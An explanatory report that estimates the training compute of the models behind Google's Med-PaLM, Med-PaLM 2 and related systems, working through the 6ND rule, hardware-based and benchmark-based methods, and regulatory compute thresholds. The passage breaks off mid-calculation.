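# Estimated training compute of the models behind Med-PaLM, AlphaEvolve, AlphaProof and AI co-scientist

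## What training compute is and how outsiders estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. Regulators are interested in it because it rises roughly with what a model can do, and because a developer can work it out before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, calls it the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release. Some proposals would cap it outright, at limits from about 10^23 to 10^26 operations. An obvious question is which useful systems such a limit would have ruled out.

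Four well-known Google systems make good test cases. Med-PaLM answers medical questions. Google adapted it from PaLM, its general language model, and later made a successor from PaLM 2. AlphaProof proves mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaEvolve looks for better algorithms by having Gemini, Google's later family of language models, repeatedly rewrite a program, and it uses automatic tests to identify improvements. AI co-scientist, which also runs on Gemini, drafts research hypotheses, then criticizes and ranks them.

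A compute cap would forbid training a model with more than a set amount of compute. A reporting threshold is milder, since the developer may still train the model but takes on extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations brings duties such as notifying the Commission and assessing risks. Both caps and thresholds apply to one model at a time. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead discusses a restriction on the compute that a whole company devotes to making its AI more capable.

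Whether a system falls above a cap depends almost entirely on its base model, the general model that it adapts or calls. Adaptation usually means fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training. In a rough calculation for Meta's Llama 3 405B, Erben and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one example of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) takes 2.43 × 10^15 operations, so 9,000 training steps with perhaps 16,000 examples each take 3.5 × 10^23. That is about 1% of what the original training took. AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist call finished models, which adds nothing to the training total. A cap that ruled out the base model would therefore have ruled out the system too, at least in the form Google built.

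The 1% figure does not hold for every model. Erben and colleagues put the share of later training stages at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length. AlphaProof does not fit the pattern because its prover is a small network with its own training run, and Gemini was used only to write the problems the prover trained on.

### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second, and is easily confused with FLOP, especially when the plural is written "FLOPs". A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a full day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which older papers call a petaflop-day. Chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, and some authors count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI,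 a research group that maintains a large public database of AI models and their training compute, counts it as two, as manufacturers do when they state chip speeds.

The 6ND rule is a short formula for estimating a language model's total training compute. It relies on the fact that nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. When the network processes a token of text, each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) is multiplied by an incoming value, and the product is added to a running sum. With these two operations per parameter, a network with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token in this step, called the forward pass.

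Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. It costs twice as much, for a reason that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* spells out. Each layer of the network needs two calculations: how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, so that training can adjust them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the layer before can do the same sum. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass did, so the two together take 4N. The adjustment itself happens only once per large batch of tokens, and its cost hardly registers. Over D tokens of training text, then, the total C is

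C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6 × N × D.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an early study of how models improve with size. *Truncate or Not?* (October 2026) still calls two operations forward and four backward the usual convention. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so at six operations per parameter, each token takes 2.43 × 10^12 operations. Training on about 15.6 trillion tokens brings the total to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

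The rule leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the network compares a token with the ones before it. This part grows with the length of the text and not with N. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, its ratio to the rest of the forward pass is the text length divided by twelve times the network's width (the number of values that represent each token). In a wide network that reads texts of moderate length, this is a few percent. Erben and colleagues checked the effect of this omission for Llama 3.1, where about 5% of the training used very long texts. The full calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula is about 6% too low, which is small compared with the other errors in these estimates.

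A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so N in the formula has to be the number of parameters active for a given token. A model with 200 billion parameters that uses 20 billion at a time takes a tenth of the compute per token that a dense model of the same size would. An outsider who knows only the total parameter count can therefore overestimate the training compute by a factor of ten.

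D is the number of tokens the model processes, so a text that the developer runs through three times counts three times. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes a scaling law in which the value of a repeated token decays exponentially. But processing a repeated token takes as many operations as processing a new one, so it counts just as much toward a cap on operations.

The factor of six can also change. Some developers freeze part of a network during fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues note that a frozen parameter takes four operations per token, because the error still has to pass back through it but no update is computed for it. Parameters that a network reuses take more than six operations per token. *Truncate or Not?* covers networks that run the same block several times for each token. The block's compute grows with T + 2B, where T is the number of forward runs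 and B is the number of backward runs. An ordinary network has one of each, so T + 2B is three, and multiplying that by 2N gives 6N.

### Working from the hardware

The other direct method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because memory and network links cannot deliver data to the chips fast enough and some calculations have to wait for others to finish. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models.

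Epoch AI's standard example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, a V100-day being one Nvidia V100 chip running for one day. The chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilization this gives

2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Two of these inputs are assumptions, because OpenAI disclosed neither the utilization nor the number format the chips used. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. The calculation uses the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the format Epoch AI thought a big company would likely have chosen in 2020. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and a wrong guess about the format can change the estimate more than a wrong guess about utilization. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on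 a single V100, Epoch AI estimates that missing details of this kind could change the answer by a factor of four.

When developers publish enough for both methods, the results agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues report an average gap of 1.4 times across 23 estimates in Epoch AI's data, and an earlier comparison by Epoch AI found no gap above 1.7 times. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because utilization is often a guess. Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware method for regulators, who can demand the logs and would expose fewer company secrets by asking about chips than about design and data. Outsiders have to use whatever the company has disclosed. For Google, that tends to be the use of TPUs, the company's own AI chips, measured in TPU-days.

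### Inferring compute from test scores

For many recent models neither method works, because the developer has disclosed neither the size nor the data nor the chips. What remains public is how well the model does on tests. Benchmark imputation turns those scores into a compute estimate. The version that Epoch AI used for its list of models above 10^25 FLOP goes as follows:

1. Collect scores on many tests, both for models whose training compute is known and for the model in question.
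2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve of score against training compute to the known models.
3. Find the unknown model's score on each curve and read off the compute that goes with it.
4. Take the median of these readings.

An S-shaped curve is flat at both ends, where nearly every model fails the test or nearly every model passes it. A one-point difference in score at either end corresponds to a large difference in compute, which is a good reason to use many tests and take the median.

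Algorithms also improve, so reaching the same score takes less compute each year. To limit the resulting distortion, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It then tested the method on models with known compute, leaving them out of the fit one at a time or as a family and estimating their compute.

| Held out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
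|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

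Over all the data points, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. This is too imprecise to show which side of a limit a nearby model falls on. In two of the seven cases above, Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama model, the true figure is below 10^25 and the estimate is above it. Most of the misses are overestimates. The worst is for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model that scored unusually well for its compute, because the method cannot distinguish an efficient model from one that used more compute.

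The same weakness explains why Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps use inference compute, which is spent running a model, so they raise scores without adding to training compute. Reasoning models also get a good deal of reinforcement learning, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as a second training stage, after the initial training on text, that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that o1's reasoning training used probably less than 10% of the compute that went into pretraining GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, with far higher returns per FLOP. Because both the intermediate steps and the reasoning training raise scores,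 a curve fitted to ordinary models would overestimate a reasoning model's training compute.

Developers could settle these questions, but they mostly keep their compute totals secret for competitive reasons. In a partial exception on December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them clearly less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) adds that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification by McCandlish. If Anthropic is right about its efficiency, estimates based on test scores are likely to be too high for its models.

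### Error ranges and what belongs in the total

Epoch AI grades the certainty of each entry in its database, and each grade corresponds to a 90% interval. "Confident" means that the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore has an interval from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, which covers most of the range of proposed caps. The grade is based on the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and training data size), so a compute figure can be more certain than its grade.

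Epoch AI's labels are also not entirely consistent. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, but its list of models above 10^25 FLOP puts GPT-4 under "low-precision", the category between "high-precision" and "speculative". It seems wiser to judge an estimate by how Epoch AI reached it than by its label.

Epoch AI's total for a model includes the compute used to train any base model it was built on, so Med-PaLM's total includes all the compute Google used to train PaLM. The database lists fine-tuning in a separate column. Epoch AI leaves out trial runs that developers make while settling on a design, and Erben and colleagues would also leave them out.

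When finished models work side by side, Erben and colleagues do not add up their training compute, because the combination doesn't change any model's parameters. So each model that AlphaEvolve or AI co-scientist calls is counted separately. Erben and colleagues would also exclude the compute of a model that writes reusable training material for another, as Gemini did for AlphaProof. But they concede that a recital of the AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count, so a regulator might decide otherwise.

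Training compute can include search done during training. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned by playing against itself, and it explored many possible continuations for every move. Erben and colleagues count that exploration as training compute because the games were useful only to the network learning from them at the time. They estimate that the exploration took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the learning step that followed took 10^11. For a system trained like this, counting only the learning steps would miss more than 99% of the compute.

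## Med-PaLM and PaLM 540B

Med-PaLM has the best-documented base model of the four systems. For PaLM 540B, Google published the parameter count, the amount of training text, the type and number of chips, the hours they ran and how efficiently they worked. These details are enough to estimate its training compute both by counting operations and from the hardware. The hardware estimate is about 50% larger, and the published figures roughly explain why.

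### From PaLM to Med-PaLM

Google announced PaLM in April 2022. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) describes a dense model, which uses all of its 540 billion parameters for every token. Google trained it on 6,144 TPU v4 chips across two large clusters called Pods. Later that year, Google fine-tuned PaLM on many tasks phrased as instructions to produce Flan-PaLM. Med-PaLM is Flan-PaLM with a small trained addition for medicine.

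*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), the *Nature* paper that introduced Med-PaLM, reports a headline score of 67.6% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Flan-PaLM, not Med-PaLM, achieved this score, which beat the best earlier result by more than 17 percentage points. Part of the score came from using more compute at inference. Flan-PaLM reasoned through each question 11 times and gave its most frequent answer, which added more than 7 points without further training.

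Singhal and colleagues developed Med-PaLM to write better answers to patients' questions, and had not yet fully analyzed its multiple-choice accuracy. Their preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), describes a preliminary experiment in which a version tuned separately for multiple-choice questions scored 67.2% on MedQA, about the same as Flan-PaLM.

The medical training made a large difference to written answers. A panel of nine clinicians rated answers to 140 questions, with one clinician rating each answer without knowing its source. They judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% for Flan-PaLM and 92.9% for answers written by other clinicians. The share of potentially harmful answers fell from 29.7% for Flan-PaLM to 5.9% for Med-PaLM, close to the clinicians' 5.7%. But 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained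 incorrect or inappropriate content, slightly more than Flan-PaLM's 16.1% and far more than the clinicians' 1.4%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM learned to write longer answers, which leave less out but are more likely to contain mistakes.

### Counting PaLM's operations

PaLM is an easy case for the 6ND rule. Because the model is dense, N is simply the full parameter count. D is easy too, since Google ran through its 780 billion tokens of text exactly once. The precise parameter count, 540.35 billion, appears in a paper on Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematics: Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. This gives

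6 × 540.35 × 10^9 × 780 × 10^9 = 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists PaLM at 2.5272 × 10^24 FLOP, exactly what the formula gives for 540 billion parameters. Epoch grades the entry "Confident", but both inputs are published, so the uncertainty about a single pass through the text is far smaller than that grade allows. The attention term, which the formula leaves out, would add only about 1% for texts of 2,048 tokens because PaLM's network is 18,432 values wide.

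Google also trained two smaller PaLM models on the same text, with 8.63 billion and 62.5 billion parameters. The same formula gives about 4.0 × 10^22 and 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP for their training. Their results give some idea of how a model trained with less compute would have performed. Singhal and colleagues found that the smallest PaLM did only slightly better than guessing on MedQA. After instruction tuning, PaLM 540B still scored more than 14 points higher than the middle model and more than 24 points higher than the smallest. This suggests that, with Google's methods of 2022, much of the medical performance depended on the full-sized training run.

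A model with a better balance of parameters and training text might have reached similar scores with less compute than Google used for PaLM. *PaLM* (2023), a blog summary, calls the model's design quite suboptimal because it had so many parameters for so little text. It compares PaLM with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from the same period with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a quarter of PaLM's total. Flan-PaLM did beat Chinchilla on the clinical topics of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, although Flan-PaLM also had instruction tuning.

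### Checking the total against the hardware

The PaLM entry in *Compute-intensive models* also records the chip time: 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips, half the machine, for another 336 hours. Together that is 8.4 million chip-hours. A TPU v4 has a peak speed of 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and Google reported a utilization of 46.2%. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the hardware method gives

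8.40 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 2.75 × 10^14 × 0.462 = 3.84 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 1.5 times the figure from counting operations, which is not an unusual gap between the two methods. For PaLM, though, a third published number helps to locate the error. During training the model processed 238,300 tokens a second, according to the blog summary *PaLM*. At that speed,

780 × 10^9 ÷ 238,300 ≈ 3.27 million seconds ≈ 909 hours.

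The recorded chip time equals 1,368 hours on all 6,144 chips. About a third of that time therefore did not advance the model through its training text. The 1,200 hours when all the chips were in use would have been enough for more than a trillion tokens, but Google used 780 billion.

The reported throughput of 238,300 tokens a second is consistent with the reported utilization of 46.2%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the formula Google used for PaLM, in which utilization is the actual throughput divided by the maximum possible throughput, and the maximum is the machine's peak speed divided by the operations needed per token. For 6,144 chips and 6N operations per token, the maximum is about 521,000 tokens a second. Taking 46.2% of that gives 241,000, within about 1% of the reported throughput, and the attention term accounts for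 most of the difference. The two reported figures are therefore the same measurement in different units. Both describe the machine's speed while training was progressing, and the hardware calculation is wrong because it applies that speed to every recorded hour.

Google's explanation for the extra hours, which Lennart Heim quotes from the PaLM paper in a forum comment, is that the chip-hours include "some downtime and repeated steps". Chips perform no operations during downtime. Steps are repeated when developers go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and train again from there, and each repeated step takes as many operations as the original. PaLM's training would have taken 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP if the lost third had been all downtime, or 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP if it had been all repeated steps at full speed. The quoted phrase doesn't give the split, so the true total could be anywhere between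 these figures.

A more recent training run had a milder form of the same problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a utilization of 21% once training was running steadily, but 18% averaged over all executed steps, because the system needed time to warm up after each restart. Multiplying the total running time of those steps by the higher figure would overstate the compute by about a sixth, and including time when no steps ran would overstate it further.

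Dividing the operations needed for PaLM's one pass through its training text by the maximum number the chips could have performed in the recorded time gives an average utilization of 30%, the bottom of the range that Epoch AI regards as typical. Someone with only the chip-hours who assumed 30% utilization would have estimated 2.5 × 10^24 operations, closer to the operation count than the estimate based on Google's own measured utilization. That is partly luck, but multiplying total hours by a utilization figure is reliable only if the figure is an average over those same hours.

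### Why PaLM has two utilization figures

Google also published a higher utilization for PaLM, 57.8%, which counts the operations that the chips repeat. The backward pass of training uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so training software often discards some and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them.

The 57.8% hardware utilization includes these recomputed operations, while the 46.2% model utilization counts only the arithmetic the model would need if memory were no constraint. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* favors model utilization because it translates directly into training speed. Heavy recomputation can keep chips busy without processing text any faster.

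Under the 6ND rule, training takes 6N operations per token. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform another 2N, for a total of 8N, so model utilization is 6/8, or 0.75, of hardware utilization. Google used this factor to convert published benchmarks for Megatron, a training system for large models, whose figures had included recomputation. For PaLM the ratio is 46.2 to 57.8, or 0.8, which implies about 7.5N operations per token. The chips therefore repeated roughly three quarters of the forward pass.

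Recomputation cannot explain the gap in the previous calculation, since the 46.2% already excludes it. Someone who used 57.8% by mistake would make the gap wider still. The possible totals are:

| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One pass through the text, necessary operations only | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| One pass through the text, with recomputed operations | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| All recorded chip time at 46.2% | 3.8 × 10^24 |
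| All recorded chip time at 57.8% | 4.8 × 10^24 |

The last row is nearly twice the first, and it assumes that the chips never stood idle. The PaLM entry in *Compute-intensive models* quotes a Google Cloud article that nearly makes the same claim, saying that PaLM held 57.8% of peak performance "over 50 days". At that pace, the chips would have processed the training text with about twelve days to spare, so 57.8% is probably the speed while training was running. The best single figure for PaLM is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the standard count of the operations needed for one pass through the text. Repeated steps added an unknown amount. A law might also count recomputed operations, which would raise the figure by a quarter.

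Both utilization figures were high for their time. In Google's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3 reached a model utilization of 21%, Megatron-Turing NLG 30% and DeepMind's Gopher 32%. Narang and Chowdhery credit the way Google divided the work among the chips, and a change to the network that let each layer's attention and feedforward calculations run in parallel. Google warns that because of this change, PaLM's figure is not directly comparable with the others.

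### How much the specialization added

Google adapted PaLM in several ways, each of which took little compute compared with the 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP of the original training. The shares below are relative to that figure.

| Model | Further training | Added FLOP | Share of PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | Instruction tuning, 512 chips for 37 hours | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.2% |
| Med-PaLM | 200 steps on 65 medical examples | about 10^19 | under 0.001% |
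| U-PaLM | 1.3 billion tokens of general text | 4.2 × 10^21 | 0.17% |
| Minerva | 26 billion tokens, mostly mathematical | 8.4 × 10^22 | 3.3% |

*Compute-intensive models* cites Google's figure of 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP for fine-tuning Flan-PaLM. Epoch AI got the same result from the hardware used, 512 chips for 37 hours, at an assumed utilization of 30%. By the 6ND rule, this corresponds to about 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion in the original training.

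Google used prompt tuning to train Med-PaLM. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers before processing it. In PaLM, each list has 18,432 numbers. Prompt tuning puts extra lists, which don't correspond to actual words, in front of the text, and training adjusts them until the model gives better answers. Med-PaLM has 100 of these lists, or 1.84 million trained numbers, about one for every 290,000 parameters in the model. Google left all the existing parameters unchanged. For the training data, Singhal and colleagues asked five clinicians to write exemplary answers to sample questions. The clinicians then discarded the unsuitable examples, leaving only 65.

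The compute for this step does not appear among the published figures, but the settings in the preprint allow a rough estimate. Training ran for 200 steps with 32 examples each, so the model processed 6,400 examples, going over each of the 65 about a hundred times. With the network itself frozen, each token took four operations per parameter instead of six. If an example had 1,000 tokens, the total would be

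4 × 540.35 × 10^9 × 6,400 × 1,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

That is about one part in 180,000 of PaLM's training compute. The length of the examples is a guess, and Google tried six combinations of settings before choosing one. But even with 2,000 tokens per example and all six runs included, the share is below 0.01%. The compute was low mainly because there was so little text, rather than because so few values were trained. Updating every parameter would have increased the compute by only half, from four operations to six.

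Google trained PaLM much further to make Minerva, on web pages with mathematical content and on scientific papers. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that this raised the score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, from 8.8% to 33.6%. Estimates of the extra compute differ. Epoch AI's entry in *Compute-intensive models* puts it at 8.5% of PaLM's, or 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This estimate is based on 1,024 chips running for 29 days and assumes that they worked as efficiently as they had for PaLM. The 26 billion training tokens that Lewkowycz and colleagues report imply 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3.3%.

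The lower number looks more reliable because it doesn't depend on an assumption about efficiency. For the chip time to match it, 1,024 chips would have had to run at only 12% utilization. Part of the discrepancy may come from the machine's name, v4-1024. In Google's cloud service, the number in such a name is the number of processor cores, and each TPU v4 has two. If the paper follows that convention, Minerva trained on 512 chips, and Epoch AI's share falls to 4.2%.

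U-PaLM, which also continued PaLM's training, is another reason to distrust compute estimates based on chip time for short runs. It trained on 1.3 billion tokens, 0.17% of PaLM's total, but used 512 chips for about five days, or 0.7% of PaLM's chip-hours. Applying Epoch AI's chip-time method for Minerva to U-PaLM would give more than four times the correct figure. For Minerva, the two methods give similar totals once PaLM's training is included, 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP from the token count and 2.7 × 10^24 from Epoch AI's method.

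## Med-PaLM 2 and PaLM 2

Med-PaLM 2, the medical system that Google announced in March 2023, is based on PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM. Google published no parameter count, token count or chip time for PaLM 2. The usual estimate of its training compute, 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, comes from two numbers in a news story about internal Google documents.

### What Google disclosed

Google launched PaLM 2 on May 10, 2023. Google's *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023) lists four sizes, which from smallest to largest are Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn, but doesn't give their parameter counts. According to TechCrunch, the only technical details Google gave at the launch were the software framework, JAX, and the type of chip, TPU v4. The PaLM 2 entry in *Compute-intensive models* records that Google's technical report withheld the model's size and architecture and gave no compute total. Outsiders can't use the hardware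 method because they don't know the number of chips or the length of the training run.

In the PaLM 2 technical report, Google describes the largest version, PaLM 2-L, as "significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model" but says it used more training compute (quoted in Willison, 2023). Elsewhere, Google calls the training corpus significantly larger than PaLM's.

PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so these statements imply that PaLM 2-L took more than that. This lower bound would be higher if Google's comparison included the steps it repeated while training PaLM, but 2.5 × 10^24 is the safe figure. PaLM 2-L must have had fewer than 540 billion parameters, but we can't calculate an upper bound on its compute because Google gave no upper limit for the amount of training text.

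### CNBC's two numbers

The week after the launch, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens. A Google spokesperson declined to comment. The 6ND rule then gives

6 × 340 × 10^9 × 3.6 × 10^12 = 7.34 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI lists the same figure in *Compute-intensive models* and grades the entry "Likely", which allows for a tenfold error in either direction. Google's own statements rule out the lower part of that range, leaving 2.5 × 10^24 to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

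By CNBC's numbers, PaLM 2 is 37% smaller than PaLM and was trained on 4.6 times as much text with 2.9 times the compute, which fits what Google said. This is only mild support, since many other pairs of numbers would fit as well. A better reason to trust the story is that CNBC reported before the launch that PaLM 2 was learning from 100 languages, and Google then confirmed it.

CNBC did not specify which of PaLM 2's four sizes has 340 billion parameters, but it is probably the largest. PaLM's three sizes were seven to nine times apart, so a larger PaLM 2 would probably have at least twice as many parameters. That would be at least 680 billion, more than PaLM has, but Google said the largest PaLM 2 was significantly smaller than PaLM.

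The calculation also assumes that PaLM 2 is a dense model, which Google did not confirm. If it were a mixture of experts, the total would be lower, but not by much. With 3.6 trillion tokens, PaLM 2 would need at least 117 billion active parameters to exceed PaLM's compute.

### How far off the estimate could be

If the estimate is too low by a factor of only 1.36, the true figure reaches 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. A model with 340 billion parameters reaches that level when trained on 4.9 trillion tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, a 2024 model with the same parameter count, trained on 9 trillion tokens, and *Compute-intensive models* puts its training compute at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether the model passed the threshold therefore depends heavily on its token count, which is the more ambiguous of CNBC's two numbers.

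"Trained on 3.6 trillion tokens" most naturally means that the model processed 3.6 trillion tokens in total. But the number could also be the size of the corpus, which the model may have gone through more than once. Two full passes would mean 7.2 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

Another number in CNBC's story helps to test this. CNBC reported, from the same documents, that LaMDA, an earlier Google model for conversation, had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Google's paper *LaMDA* (2022) describes a corpus of 1.56 trillion words, or 2.81 trillion tokens, but the model processed only a small part of it. Google used 1,024 TPU v3 chips for 57.7 days at 56.5% utilization, which comes to about 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP. For a model with 137 billion parameters, that corresponds to about 430 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives a higher count,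 674 billion, but this is still less than half of CNBC's number.

CNBC's 1.5 trillion is therefore closest to the number of words in LaMDA's corpus, 1.56 trillion. However, 1.56 would normally round to 1.6, and Google may have trained a later LaMDA on more text. If CNBC's figure is a word count, the 3.6 trillion for PaLM 2 could be one too.

In that case the estimate would be too low, because a text has more tokens than words. The ratio depends on how a model splits up its text. LaMDA's corpus had 1.8 tokens per word. At that rate, 3.6 trillion words would be 6.5 trillion tokens, and one pass would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's usual conversion of 0.75 words per token would give 4.8 trillion tokens and 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of 10^25.

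The LaMDA comparison also allows for an error in the other direction. If 3.6 trillion is the size of the corpus, in words or in tokens, Google may have stopped training before using all of it. The floor limits this error too, because a dense model with 340 billion parameters must train on at least 1.24 trillion tokens to use more compute than PaLM.

Another approach is to estimate the amount of training text from the model's size. Google's product page *PaLM 2* attributes the model's efficiency to "compute-optimal scaling", which means increasing model size and training data in proportion. A common rule for compute-optimal training is 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla, the model usually associated with the rule, had about 19, by the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. PaLM had 1.4, and CNBC's numbers give PaLM 2 10.6. At 20 tokens per parameter, PaLM 2 would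 have processed 6.8 trillion tokens, and its training would have used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is weak evidence on its own. Google said that model size and data should grow together but gave no ratio, and the calculation uses CNBC's parameter count but not its token count. Still, the rule lends some support to the other high estimates. Two passes through 3.6 trillion tokens would be 21 tokens per parameter, and 3.6 trillion words, converted at LaMDA's ratio of tokens to words, would be 19.

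| Assumption | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Google's statements only | unknown | more than 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3.6 trillion tokens, one pass | 3.6 trillion | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| 3.6 trillion words, one pass, 0.75 words per token | 4.8 trillion | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.6 trillion words, one pass, 1.8 tokens per word | 6.5 trillion | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 6.8 trillion | 1.4 × 10^25 |
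| 3.6 trillion tokens, two passes | 7.2 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 |

PaLM 2 was probably trained on one pass through 3.6 trillion tokens. CNBC's wording suggests this, and CNBC compared the number with PaLM's 780 billion, which is a count of tokens processed. Nothing Google or CNBC published points to a second pass. The possibility that the 3.6 trillion are words instead of tokens is harder to dismiss because of LaMDA. Training PaLM 2 probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, but most of the plausible errors would raise this estimate, and a true total of 1.3 × 10^25 would not be very surprising.

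The choice of estimation method could affect the compute estimate for PaLM 2 as much as errors in the leaked numbers. For PaLM, the estimate from chip-hours was 1.5 times the estimate from counting operations. The same ratio for PaLM 2 would give 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even if both of CNBC's numbers are exactly right.

### Which PaLM 2 is in Med-PaLM 2

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Med-PaLM 2 in detail. Its main text identifies the base model only as PaLM 2 and doesn't give its size. The *Nature Medicine* version, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), does the same. Google's launch post for PaLM 2 presents Med-PaLM 2 as one of its applications and doesn't give a size either.

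Google most likely used the largest version, PaLM 2-L. This is an inference from Google's aim of a record score and from the original PaLM, whose smaller models did far worse on the MedQA exam questions. If Google used a smaller version, Med-PaLM 2's training compute was lower than PaLM 2-L's by an unknown amount. The floor of 2.5 × 10^24 would not apply either, because Google's comparison with PaLM covers only the largest model. The 7.3 × 10^24 estimate therefore depends on both Google having used PaLM 2-L and the leak being accurate.

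Med-PaLM 2 may also have been built on a different version of PaLM 2 from the one Google launched in May 2023, though this is a smaller uncertainty. Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on March 14, eight weeks before that launch, and kept updating PaLM 2 afterwards.

The medical training hardly affects the total compute. Google trained Med-PaLM 2 with instruction fine-tuning, as it had Flan-PaLM, instead of the prompt tuning it used for Med-PaLM. The data consisted of 193,064 examples, nearly all of them multiple-choice questions: 182,822 from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and 10,178 from MedQA. The other 64 examples were answers to consumers' health questions. They made up a quarter of the training mixture, so each appeared many times during training.

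MedMCQA made up 37.5% of the mixture. To go through all of it once, the model would have had to process about 488,000 examples in total. At a generous 1,000 tokens each, and with 340 billion parameters, this gives

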